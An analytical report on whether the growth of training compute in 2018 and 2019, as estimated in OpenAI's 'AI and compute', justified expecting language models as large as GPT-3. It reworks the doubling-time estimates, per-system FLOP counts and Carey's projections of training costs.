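# The 2018 and 2019 training-compute trend as a reason to expect larger language models

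## What training compute is and what a trend in it can show

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single machine-learning model. It excludes trial runs and the computing needed later, when people use the model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text) more than a hundred times the size of the one it had published in 2019. In 2018 or 2019, would the growth rate of training compute alone have been a good reason to expect language models that large?

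The compute curve is an input trend, meaning a trend in what people put into AI systems (compute, money, size) rather than what the systems can do. OpenAI chose compute partly because it is "unusually quantifiable", while progress in algorithms and data is hard to track. The ease of measuring compute does not settle how much can be inferred from the trend.

This report refers repeatedly to six systems. AlexNet, the image-recognition network described in Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design, for machine translation in 2017, and later language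 models adopted it. GPT (2018) was OpenAI's first transformer language model and had about 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt some tasks with no further training, from the wording of its input alone. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that it could pick up many tasks from a handful of examples in its input.

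### Operations, parameters and tokens

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, so a count of FLOPs measures an amount of computation. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a machine performs each second.

The compute needed to train a language model depends on the number of parameters and the amount of text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web text for its experiments in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

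Kaplan and colleagues also give the standard shortcut for counting. When a transformer processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then runs a second, backward calculation to work out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. So every token costs about 6 FLOP per parameter, and

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed.

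The shortcut leaves out part of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues estimated that this part was usually less than 10% of the total compute for the models they compared.

Training compute is unwieldy to write in FLOP, so OpenAI in 2018 preferred a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day. Since a day has 86,400 seconds, this equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit multiplies a rate by a time. A hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1.4 petaflop/s-days.

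Two conventions can mislead readers who compare compute figures. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, but OpenAI counted two, as does the research institute Epoch AI, which sets out its methods in *Estimation*. Also, a petaflop/s-day measures the operations that chips actually perform, and chips run well below their advertised speed. OpenAI usually assumed 33% of the advertised speed for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of this work). At that rate, a machine with a nominal speed of one petaflop/s takes three days to deliver one petaflop/s-day.

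### Doubling times and straight lines

Something that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. On an ordinary chart, such a series looks flat for years and then rises steeply, and the early points are too close to zero to see. A logarithmic chart gives each factor of ten the same height, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. An analyst takes the logarithm of each system's compute, fits a line through the points by date, and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

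A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year. The table shows this factor, calculated for the doubling times relevant here.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | about 205,000 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 32 times |
| 18 months | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |

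On a logarithmic chart of training compute, errors in the slope affect a forecast much more than errors in individual points. Misjudging one system's compute by a factor of two moves its point by less than a third of the distance between tenfold gridlines. OpenAI first published a doubling time of 3.5 months and later gave 3.4. That change is too small to see on the chart, but over five years the shorter figure yields about 40% more compute (2^(60/3.4) ÷ 2^(60/3.5) = 1.42). With a doubling time of 6 months instead of 3.4, the forecast for compute after five years is about 1/200 as large.

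### Moore's law as the ordinary expectation

Before 2018, people usually judged growth in computing against Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had been doubling every year. He saw no reason for this rate to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components by 1975, up from about 50. He extrapolated from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he judged that the industry had met his projection and revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

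The popular figure of 18 months is the doubling time that people derived for computing speed, given that smaller transistors also run faster (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*). It has been confused ever since with Moore's own figure of two years for transistor density. OpenAI first compared its trend with an 18-month Moore's law, as a passage preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* shows, but the current wording has two years. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), a news report from the day after publication, applied the 18 months to transistor density. The choice of figure hardly affects the comparison, because over the period that OpenAI examined, doubling every two years gives growth of 7 times and doubling every 18 months gives 12 times, while OpenAI found growth of more than 300,000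 times.

The expectation that training compute would follow Moore's law assumed constant budgets, since a laboratory that spends the same sum every year gets more compute only as fast as operations become cheaper. Krizhevsky and colleagues similarly wrote in the AlexNet paper that their experiments suggested results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". As late as March 2019, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) still based its expectation of "massively more computation" on the falling cost of each operation and did not mention rising budgets.

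The older record fits this picture, though researchers only assembled it afterwards. In an addendum to its analysis, OpenAI found that training compute for learning systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found a doubling time of 21 months across 19 systems published between 1952 and 2010. A forecaster in 2017 who assumed that compute grew by a factor of 1.4 or 1.6 a year would have been in line with half a century of practice, but badly wrong about the previous five years.

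### Four claims that are easy to run together

"Compute is growing tenfold a year, so expect much more powerful language models" sounds like one inference. It contains four claims:

1. Training compute has grown at a given rate.
2. It will go on growing at about that rate.
3. Language models will receive the additional compute.
4. Language models will be better for it.

Some people treated past growth in training compute as direct evidence of future capability. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from within a year of OpenAI's analysis, says the doubling time had at first seemed like evidence "that powerful AI is closer than we think".

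A trend in an input such as training compute can show past growth, subject to the usual disputes about data. It also bears on whether growth will continue, and there is some general evidence that extrapolation is reasonable. Farmer and Lafond used cost records for 53 technologies to forecast later costs from successive past dates, using only the data available at each date. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, in a way that their model could predict.

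That evidence covers only part of the case, because Farmer and Lafond studied the cost of a unit of technology. OpenAI attributed its trend mainly to researchers who found ways to run more chips at once and were "willing to pay the economic cost of doing so". If the price of an operation halves every two years, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of about 8 (11.5 ÷ 1.4) has to come from bigger budgets, longer runs or better use of the chips, and studies of falling solar-panel prices don't show how long growth from those sources will last. OpenAI conceded that past trends "are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue".

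Whether language models would receive the compute depends on what people choose to train. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, the computers that AI researchers used became cheaper and more numerous from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to a single program stayed at about one million instructions a second. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding of steady growth over the same decades, but OpenAI tracked a few well-known learning systems, while Moravec described AI programs in general. His main exception was computer chess. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a page with the same history, attributes this exception to the game's prestige, which led large computer companies to lend researchers their most powerful machines.

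Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* records that Go-playing programs were the first to pass 10^23 FLOP and that language models took two years to catch up. So a record run, one that used more compute than any publicly known run before it, need not involve language. The headroom for language models is the ratio of the compute used in the record run in any field to that used for the largest language model at the same date. If the headroom is large, language models can grow a great deal without setting a new record, provided that somebody decides to use the compute on them. The trend gives the size of the headroom, but to predict that somebody would use it, a forecaster in 2018 needed other facts, such as that the transformer ran well on many chips at once or that a well-funded laboratory was interested in text.

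The compute curve doesn't show whether the models would be better. Showing that requires performance scaling, the measured relation between a model's size, data or compute and how well it does. Kaplan and colleagues measured this relation for language models in January 2020. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position, and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When compute was allocated optimally, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. If compute doubled every 3.4 months, a year of growth would therefore cut the loss by about 12% (11.5^−0.05 = 0.885). The exponent had to come from experiments, because every point on OpenAI's chart would also have been compatible with an exponent half as large.

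OpenAI wrote in its 2018 analysis that in many domains more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". The analysis contains no measurements to support this claim. OpenAI also acknowledged that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms, and that important results still come from training runs that use modest amounts of compute. Its examples of modest runs included the original transformer, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days.

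I think rising spending is only weak evidence of results. Budgets that grow eightfold each year show that buyers expected a return, but before 2018 they had mostly been buying image recognition, translation and games. Strictly speaking, a forecast of larger language models needs no premise about their quality. But laboratories pay for size because they expect something in return, so anyone who doubted the benefit had reason to doubt that the compute would go to language at all.

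### What makes the trend checkable

Despite these gaps, outsiders could recompute the trend's data from published papers, which set it apart from most arguments about the future of AI in 2018. The AlexNet paper gives the type and number of chips and the days of training. For the transformer, OpenAI's figure of 0.089 petaflop/s-days equals 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI later went through the network layer by layer and got 6.97 × 10^18, about 10% less. Sevilla and colleagues published their data on 123 systems, and Epoch AI now maintains a public database of more than 3,500 models.

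The trend also yields forecasts with a date and a number, which can later be checked. If compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months for two more years, the largest training run will use about 133 times as much compute (2^(24/3.4)). Moore made this kind of forecast when he predicted 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. The same article correctly predicted home computers and portable communications equipment, but he could not have derived those predictions from the trend in component counts.

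For the check to be fair, a forecaster also has to state whether the extrapolation starts from the fitted line or the latest record. If the latest record is three times the line's value, this choice changes every later forecast by a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest value, which gave more accurate forecasts on average in their tests, especially over short periods.

Checking the trend also depends on what laboratories disclose. OpenAI could include only systems whose developers had published enough to estimate the compute, and it suspected that companies might already be running unpublished jobs as large as AlphaGo Zero's. Epoch AI treats a well-documented estimate as accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction, but allows a factor of 31 when it has to guess essential details, as it did for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-3 required no such guess because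 Brown and colleagues listed its parameter count, training tokens and resulting compute in an appendix.

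## OpenAI's 2018 estimate of a 3.4-month doubling

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute* on OpenAI's blog on 16 May 2018. They measured the compute used to train a single model, which they called "the number most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". They considered the speed of one GPU and the capacity of the biggest data centre less relevant. A company with a warehouse full of chips cannot necessarily use them all to train one model, because hardware and algorithms both limit how far the work can be split up.

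The chart shows 15 systems from 2012 to 2017. OpenAI included a result if it was relatively well known, used a lot of compute for its time, and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. It set no numerical threshold for any of these criteria. Seven systems mainly concern image recognition, four play games, two translate text, one recognises speech, and one is a method for designing other networks automatically. None is a language model like GPT, which OpenAI released a month after publishing the chart.

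In calculating its totals, OpenAI ignored ensembles, in which several separately trained networks vote on an answer, and counted each addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of numerical precision. Chips can do low-precision arithmetic faster, so a laboratory that switches to it gets more operations from the same hardware, which the chart shows as growth in compute.

### Two ways to count AlexNet's operations

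OpenAI's preferred method was to count the operations in the network itself. For AlexNet, OpenAI gives this sum:

Training makes 90 passes through 1.2 million images, with 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image in the forward pass. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, and including the backward pass triples the total. Training therefore takes about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

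The 2 and the 3 multiply to the same factor of 6 as in the shortcut for language models. The 2 is there because each multiply-add counts as two operations, and the 3 because training, which includes a backward calculation, takes three times as much computation as processing the image alone. The shortcut doesn't work for AlexNet because an image network applies the same weights at many positions in the picture. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters but performs 750 million multiply-adds per image, so its operations have to be counted layer by layer.

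The printed inputs multiply to 4.86 × 10^17, or 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI presumably rounded them for display, and the difference is far too small to matter here.

The other method needs no knowledge of the network. It starts from the hardware and the training time, which for AlexNet were two GPUs and "between five and six days":

2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s each × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

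The 0.33 reflects OpenAI's usual assumption, based on its own experience, that GPUs run at 33% of their advertised speed. For CPUs, it used 17%. The estimate is proportional to this figure, so a team that ran its GPUs at 50% would have performed about 1.5 times as many operations as estimated. OpenAI used 50% for DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu.

OpenAI used the operation count for most of the systems and GPU time for "a significant minority", computed both where it could, and in most cases checked with the researchers concerned. It aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. The calculations in the appendix suggest that this was realistic, since it gives both figures for five systems and they never differ by more than about 40%:

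| System | Counting operations | GPU time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

All figures are in petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI's estimate for Google's Neural Machine Translation system, the largest text system on the chart, is much less certain. OpenAI had the hardware and training time of a research version, which come to about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI guessed a factor of about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days.

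### How much of the slope rests on a few systems

OpenAI shows its calculations for 11 of the 15 systems, but not for AlphaGo Zero, on which the headline growth of 300,000 times depends. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Carey thanks Hernandez for discussions, so the number may well have come from OpenAI.

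With that figure, anyone can recompute the trend from its two endpoints. The ratio between AlphaGo Zero and AlexNet is 1,860 ÷ 0.0058, or about 320,000, which is 18.3 doublings. AlexNet won its contest in September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero appeared 61 months later, in October 2017. Dividing 61 by 18.3 gives 3.3 months per doubling. OpenAI fitted a line through all 15 points and got a similar figure, 3.43 months.

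A mistake in AlphaGo Zero's compute would have changed the doubling time only slightly, because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of a very large ratio. If AlphaGo Zero had used a third of 1,860 petaflop/s-days, the same arithmetic would give 3.7 months, and if it had used three times 1,860, it would give 3.1 months.

Leaving systems out of the fit has larger effects. The table below lists the 12 systems with an available figure and the month each first appeared. It uses the GPU-time figure for AlexNet and, for the others, the operation count where OpenAI gives one.

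| System | Task | First appeared | Petaflop/s-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout | images | July 2012 | 0.0021 |
| AlexNet | images | September 2012 | 0.0058 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | images | November 2013 | 0.0062 |
| DQN | Atari games | December 2013 | 0.000027 |
| Seq2Seq | translation | September 2014 | 0.085 |
| VGG | images | September 2014 | 0.098 |
| DeepSpeech2 | speech | December 2015 | 0.30 |
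| ResNets | images | December 2015 | 0.117 |
| Neural Machine Translation | translation | September 2016 | 79 |
| Xception | images | October 2016 | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | network design | November 2016 | 22 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | October 2017 | 1,860 |

The other three systems on the chart are GoogleNet (images), AlphaZero (board games) and a program for one-against-one matches of the video game Dota. An ordinary least-squares line through the logarithms of these 12 values gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, so the missing three do not change the picture much. The same calculation with some systems removed or added gives the following (arithmetic from the values above):

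| Systems in the fit | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| All 12 | 3.3 months |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.7 months |
| Without DQN | 3.6 months |
| Without either | 4.2 months |
| All 12 plus the original transformer | 3.8 months |
| Only the eight up to the end of 2015 | 5.6 months |

Any of these would still have been several times faster than Moore's law, so the broad finding holds. The exact pace is less certain. A doubling time of 4.2 months means growth of about 7 times a year, compared with 11.5 times for 3.4 months.

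The bottom row shows that growth on the chart was uneven. From AlexNet to DeepSpeech2, compute rose about 50-fold in 39 months, doubling about every 7 months. From DeepSpeech2 to AlphaGo Zero, it rose 6,200-fold in 22 months, doubling every 1.7 months. A straight line through the whole period averages these two rates, and 15 points are too few to tell whether the later pace was a new trend or a burst.

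If a forecaster had done OpenAI's analysis at the end of 2015, the eight systems then available would have given a doubling time of 5.6 months. Projecting to October 2017 at that rate would have given about 2 petaflop/s-days from the fitted line, or 4.5 from the latest record. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860. The forecaster would have been right that compute was outpacing Moore's law, but would have underestimated compute less than two years ahead by a factor of several hundred. The same method could also produce an equally large overestimate.

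AlphaGo Zero was also well above the trendline, even though it was one of the 12 systems used to fit it. The line passes through about 150 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero used 12 times as much compute. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that is also called *AI and Compute*, put OpenAI's trendline at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release. Extrapolating back 31 months at 3.4 months per doubling gives about 36 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, which would put AlphaGo Zero some 50 times above the line. On either estimate, AlphaGo Zero was at least a year ahead of the trend. A forecast made in 2018 would therefore differ by a factor of 12 to 50 depending on whether it started from the line or from the latest record.

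### Choosing systems because they were large

OpenAI chose its systems partly because they used a lot of compute. Applying that criterion equally strictly every year would raise the trend line without necessarily changing its slope, and the line would fairly represent the work that used the most compute. It would be weak evidence about ordinary research, and OpenAI did not claim otherwise. But if the criterion became stricter or looser over time, the slope would change.

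DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, is hard to reconcile with the rule. It appeared more than a year after AlexNet and used about 1/200 of AlexNet's compute. In reactions that Synced collected the day after publication, the reporter Dave Gershgorn said the most interesting part of the chart was how much of an outlier DQN remained. Because DQN is a very low point near the left end of the chart, it makes the fitted line steeper. Dropping it lengthens the doubling time about as much as dropping AlphaGo Zero does.

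OpenAI also published an appendix of important results that had needed little compute, and said that these did not affect its quantitative analysis. One of them, a translation system from September 2014 that introduced the attention mechanism, used 0.018 petaflop/s-days. That is nearly 700 times as much as DQN, which OpenAI placed on the main chart. OpenAI gives only upper limits for several others:

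- less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days for generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images
- less than 0.0007 for Adam, a procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training
- less than 0.00045 for Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers
- less than 0.0000055 for variational autoencoders, another way to generate data.

The transformer is also on this list. It used about 1/21,000 of AlphaGo Zero's compute (0.089 ÷ 1,860) and appeared four months earlier. Later language models used attention, the transformer and Adam, all from this list, so anyone interested in language had reason to read the appendix as closely as the chart. In 2018 the appendix could be read in two opposite ways. It could mean that progress in language did not need much compute, or that language research had not yet used the compute available. The chart could not show which was right.

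Some of the entries also include more than training a single model on existing data. Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. Its 22 petaflop/s-days average 0.0017 per network, less than a third of what AlexNet had used four years earlier. AlphaGo Zero generated its training data by playing millions of games against itself. OpenAI reasonably counted this work, since neither result would exist without it. But these runs don't show that anyone in 2017 could usefully use 1,000 petaflop/s-days to train one large network on a fixed body of text, which is how a language model is trained.

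The phrase "largest AI training runs" is also imprecise, because only about half of the 12 systems in the table used more compute than all the earlier ones. Including only record runs would have made the chart more consistent but left very few points. Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record-setting systems, because outliers are likely to dominate the trends and because such systems reflect expensive efforts to beat the state of the art more than the general growth of compute. When they re-estimated the trend in 2022, they found a slower doubling time than OpenAI had and attributed the difference partly to OpenAI's small sample.

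### Corrections and the 2019 addendum

OpenAI later corrected two figures in the post's opening paragraph, the 3.5-month doubling time and the 18-month doubling period for Moore's law. The second correction lowered the growth Moore's law would have produced since 2012 from 12-fold to 7-fold. OpenAI disclosed this change in a footnote labelled "correction", which appears at the sentence on Moore's law in a copy of the post from OpenAI's feed.

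The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months looks like a rounding correction rather than a new fit, because the original caption, which AI Impacts preserved, already gave the fitted line's doubling time as 3.43 months. The older figure stayed in use because people had started to build on it. Carey still used 3.5 months in July 2018 to project how long the trend could last.

Both versions of the comparison slightly overstate growth under Moore's law. Growing 7 times takes about 67 months with a doubling every two years, and growing 12 times takes about 65 months with a doubling every 18 months. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are only 61 months apart, which gives growth of about 6 times at the slower rate and 10 times at the faster one. The discrepancy is trivial compared with the 300,000-fold growth in training compute.

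In November 2019, OpenAI researchers Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published an addendum on older systems. Sevilla and colleagues count ten papers in it. The expanded chart starts with the perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1959, and includes NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. OpenAI used these older systems to estimate that training compute doubled every two years up to 2012.

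The older estimates are much rougher. Computers varied more in design and many papers left out details of the machines, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. This hardly matters over half a century, because a tenfold error at one end is about three doublings, while a two-year doubling time over 53 years gives 26.

The addendum strengthened the case that compute for leading systems began growing faster around 2012. The 2018 chart started that year, so it could not rule out equally fast growth before then, which the longer record makes implausible. The longer record also shows little trace of the "AI winters", when funding for the field collapsed. OpenAI noted that it had left out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which had attracted much of the investment in those decades.

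The November 2019 addendum added no data on whether the fast trend would last. Its text describes the modern era as running "from 2012 to now", but its chart has the same 15 modern systems as in 2018, the latest being AlphaZero from December 2017. Almost two years had passed since then, enough for about seven more doublings. The restated "3.4 months" was the old fit shown next to new historical data, though a reader could easily take it for a new measurement.

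OpenAI found it difficult to draw a strong conclusion about the trend's causes from the data alone, but thought the trend probably reflected both how much compute researchers could get and their willingness to use it for larger experiments. It recommended that governments consider giving academic researchers more money, since some kinds of AI research were becoming too expensive for them.

### What drove the growth and how long it might last

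OpenAI divided the modern period into stages according to what limited the size of a training run. Before 2012, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs because few groups had the software and machines to train on many at once. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 faster GPUs. These projects usually split the work through data parallelism, in which each chip processes different examples and the chips then combine their results. Adding chips had diminishing returns, so larger runs had limited value during this period, according to OpenAI.

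OpenAI credited the jump in 2016 and 2017 to methods that could use many more chips. Researchers learned to process very large batches of examples between weight updates. Architecture search could train thousands of candidate networks in parallel. In expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, a program searches for good moves and then trains on the results. Many machines can play the games for this training at once. Google's custom chips, called TPUs, and faster connections between chips also helped. OpenAI said these methods had raised the limits on how many chips could be used, "at least for some applications".

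That qualification matters for language models because the steepest part of the curve came largely from work that divides into separate pieces, such as playing games or testing candidate networks. The record in Go did not establish whether training a single language model could use as many chips, which depended on batch sizes and the design of the network.

The calculations in the appendix can be used to separate the sources of growth for individual systems. AlexNet used 2 GPUs for 5.5 days, and Xception, an image network from 2016, used 60 GPUs for 30 days. Xception had 30 times as many chips, ran them 5.5 times as long, and each chip was about 5.4 times as fast, so it used nearly 900 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for half of this growth, while longer training and faster chips account for about a quarter each. For Neural Architecture Search, which used 800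 GPUs, extra chips account for about 70% of the growth over AlexNet.

This agrees with OpenAI's own explanation, which ranked parallel chips and the willingness to pay for them ahead of custom hardware. Synced nevertheless reported that OpenAI attributed the increase largely to hardware development. The difference matters for a forecast because a laboratory's budget limits how many chips it can add. Training time is also limited, since a laboratory that has gone from five days to a month cannot repeat that increase many times before its researchers are waiting years for a result.

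Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, told Synced that the chart only showed the "increasing availability of resources" to researchers, who like playing with bigger toys. OpenAI would have agreed that more resources were available, but it also thought economic incentives would keep them growing.

OpenAI gave reasons for and against expecting the trend to continue. Start-ups were developing AI chips, and some claimed that these would greatly increase the number of operations per unit of energy within one or two years. Several of the new parallel methods might also combine, so that two methods that each allowed ten times as many chips might together allow a hundred times as many. Stephen Merity, a former Salesforce researcher, similarly told Synced that if some technique could use vast compute effectively for a real task, the amount available for it was "astronomical".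 But OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency.

OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost "single digit millions of dollars" to buy. Each run cost much less, because the chips could be reused for other work. Most neural-network computing went into running finished models, so companies already owned, or could afford, much larger fleets of chips to use for training. OpenAI wrote that the trend could therefore continue for "several more years" with enough economic incentive. It concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

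In that sentence, OpenAI warned against confidence that growth would stop, which is easy to misread as a forecast that it would continue. Someone who gave continued growth even odds could accept the warning. It was enough for OpenAI's purpose of arguing that work on safety and on malicious uses of AI should start immediately, because a reasonable possibility of rapid progress justifies a precaution. But someone deciding whether to plan for a language model of a particular size in 2020 needed a probability, and the post did not include one.

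Spare capacity in data centres, new chips and commercial incentives were reasons to expect some further growth whether the doubling time had been 3.4 months or 6, but they did not support the exact rate. At a 3.4-month doubling time, the hardware would soon become too expensive. OpenAI put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". Hardware worth $5 million would have to grow 200,000 times to reach that sum, which would take five years at that rate.

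## The cost projections of 2018 and the dispute over what the trend meant

OpenAI had measured the room for growth against the world's annual hardware spending. Two months later, in July 2018, Carey, a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how much a single buyer could afford to spend on one training run. He concluded that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years at most. His estimate depended on how fast the cost of the largest run was rising, what the largest run so far had cost, and how much anyone could pay for one.

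### How fast the cost was rising

With a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold in 0.969 years (3.5 ÷ log10 2 ÷ 12). Cost grows more slowly because operations get cheaper. Carey took his price trends from AI Impacts, which had found that the price of an operation fell tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century (halving every 14 months), but only tenfold every 12 years or so in recent data (halving every 43 months).

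In powers of ten, the yearly rise in training cost equals the rise in compute minus the fall in the price of compute. Compute rises tenfold every 0.969 years, or by 1.032 powers of ten a year. If price falls tenfold every 12 years (0.083 powers of ten a year), cost rises by 0.949 powers of ten a year, or tenfold every 1.05 years. If price falls tenfold every 4 years (0.25 powers of ten a year), cost rises by 0.782 powers of ten a year, or tenfold every 1.28 years.

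Carey published an interval of 1.1 to 1.4 years because his third footnote contains a slip. It multiplies by 0.969 where it should divide. The number 0.969 is how many years compute takes to grow tenfold, but the footnote treats it as the number of tenfold steps in a year. If compute grew exactly tenfold a year, both numbers would be 1 and the slip would make no difference. Since 0.969 is close to 1, correcting it only brings his main dates forward by three to six months:

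| | Carey's footnotes | Corrected (arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost rises tenfold in | 1.13 to 1.39 years | 1.05 to 1.28 years |
| A $20 billion run, from $10 million | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| A $200 billion run, from $10 million | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| A $200 billion run, if new chips also make compute 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2 to 10.2 years | 7.7 to 9.3 years |

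Even the faster decline in prices accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude (0.25 ÷ 1.032), and the slower one accounts for 8%. The rest has to come from higher spending, so the cost of the largest run would have to grow six- to ninefold every year.

### What AlphaGo Zero cost

Carey estimated from two lines of evidence that AlphaGo Zero, the largest run he knew of, cost about $10 million, including the trial runs before the final one.

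Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that the company trained the system on hardware that cost up to $35 million and that other projects used the same machines. Carey allowed for this sharing and for other expenses such as electricity, and estimated the cost at $10 million to $30 million.

Carey also worked from rental prices. Google charged the public $6.50 an hour for one of its TPU chips, and at that price the final run would have cost $35 million. He guessed that renting was about ten times as expensive as Google's internal cost. That put the final run at about $3 million, and the total with trial runs at $3 million to $10 million. This range overlaps with his other one only at $10 million.

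The $35 million in both calculations is a coincidence, since Hassabis was talking about the price of machines that DeepMind kept, and the other figure is a rental cost. The rental figure matches one in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post from that March, which shows how an outsider could derive it. DeepMind's paper does not give the number of machines that played the training games, but it reports 4.9 million games in 72 hours and about 0.4 seconds of computing per move. At 211 moves per game, that requires 1,595 machines with four TPUs each, at a rental cost of about $3 million for the smaller of DeepMind's two experiments. The larger one ran for 40 days, played 29 million games and used a network with twice as many layers, which should take about twice as long per move. Its rental cost would therefore be $3 million × (29 ÷ 4.9) × 2, or about $35 million.

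*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough check on Carey's guesses. It estimated the cost of leading models released up to 2023, separating the price of buying the hardware from its amortized cost, the share of its value that a training run uses up. For GPT-4 it estimated $800 million to buy the hardware but only $40 million in amortized hardware and energy. Across the models studied, purchase prices were 10 to 100 times the amortized cost, and cloud rental was about twice the amortized cost on average, where Carey had assumed ten times. The paper also estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run.

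Applied to AlphaGo Zero, these ratios give very different answers depending on the starting point (arithmetic):

- From rental prices: $35 million ÷ 2 × (1.2 to 4) = $21 million to $70 million.
- From the purchase price: $35 million ÷ (10 to 100) × (1.2 to 4) = $0.4 million to $14 million.

Ratios from later models may not apply to a run from 2017, and Google paid less for its own chips than its customers did. Still, $10 million could easily be several times too low or more than ten times too high. OpenAI had said it believed that even the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, which suggests a lower cost.

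An error like this has only a limited effect on Carey's projection. If costs rise tenfold in little more than a year, a starting figure ten times too high moves the date of the limit by only 13 to 15 months.

### What a company or a government could pay

Carey set the ceiling for a private training run at $20 billion, based on the annual research and development budgets of Amazon ($22.6 billion) and Google ($16.6 billion). For governments, he assumed that the United States could spend 1% of its annual GDP, or $200 billion, on one AI experiment. His precedents were the Manhattan Project, which used about 1% of GDP, and NASA during the Apollo programme, which used about 0.5%.

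Both ceilings are very generous. A company that reached $20 billion would be spending a whole year's research budget on one training run. The Manhattan Project comparison overstates the project's yearly share of GDP, because the source that Carey quotes divides three years of spending by one year's GDP. The project took an average of about a third of 1% of GDP a year, and it paid for factories, laboratories and several weapons.

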